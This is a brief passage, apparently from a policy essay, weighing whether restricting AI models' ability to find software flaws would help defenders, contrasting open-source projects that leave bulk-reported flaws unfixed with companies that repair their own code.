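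As models improve, the restriction would leave defenders better off only if the models mostly found flaws that became public before anyone could fix them. This is possible in some open-source projects, because few of the flaws reported in bulk get fixed. It is less likely at companies that search and repair their own code.
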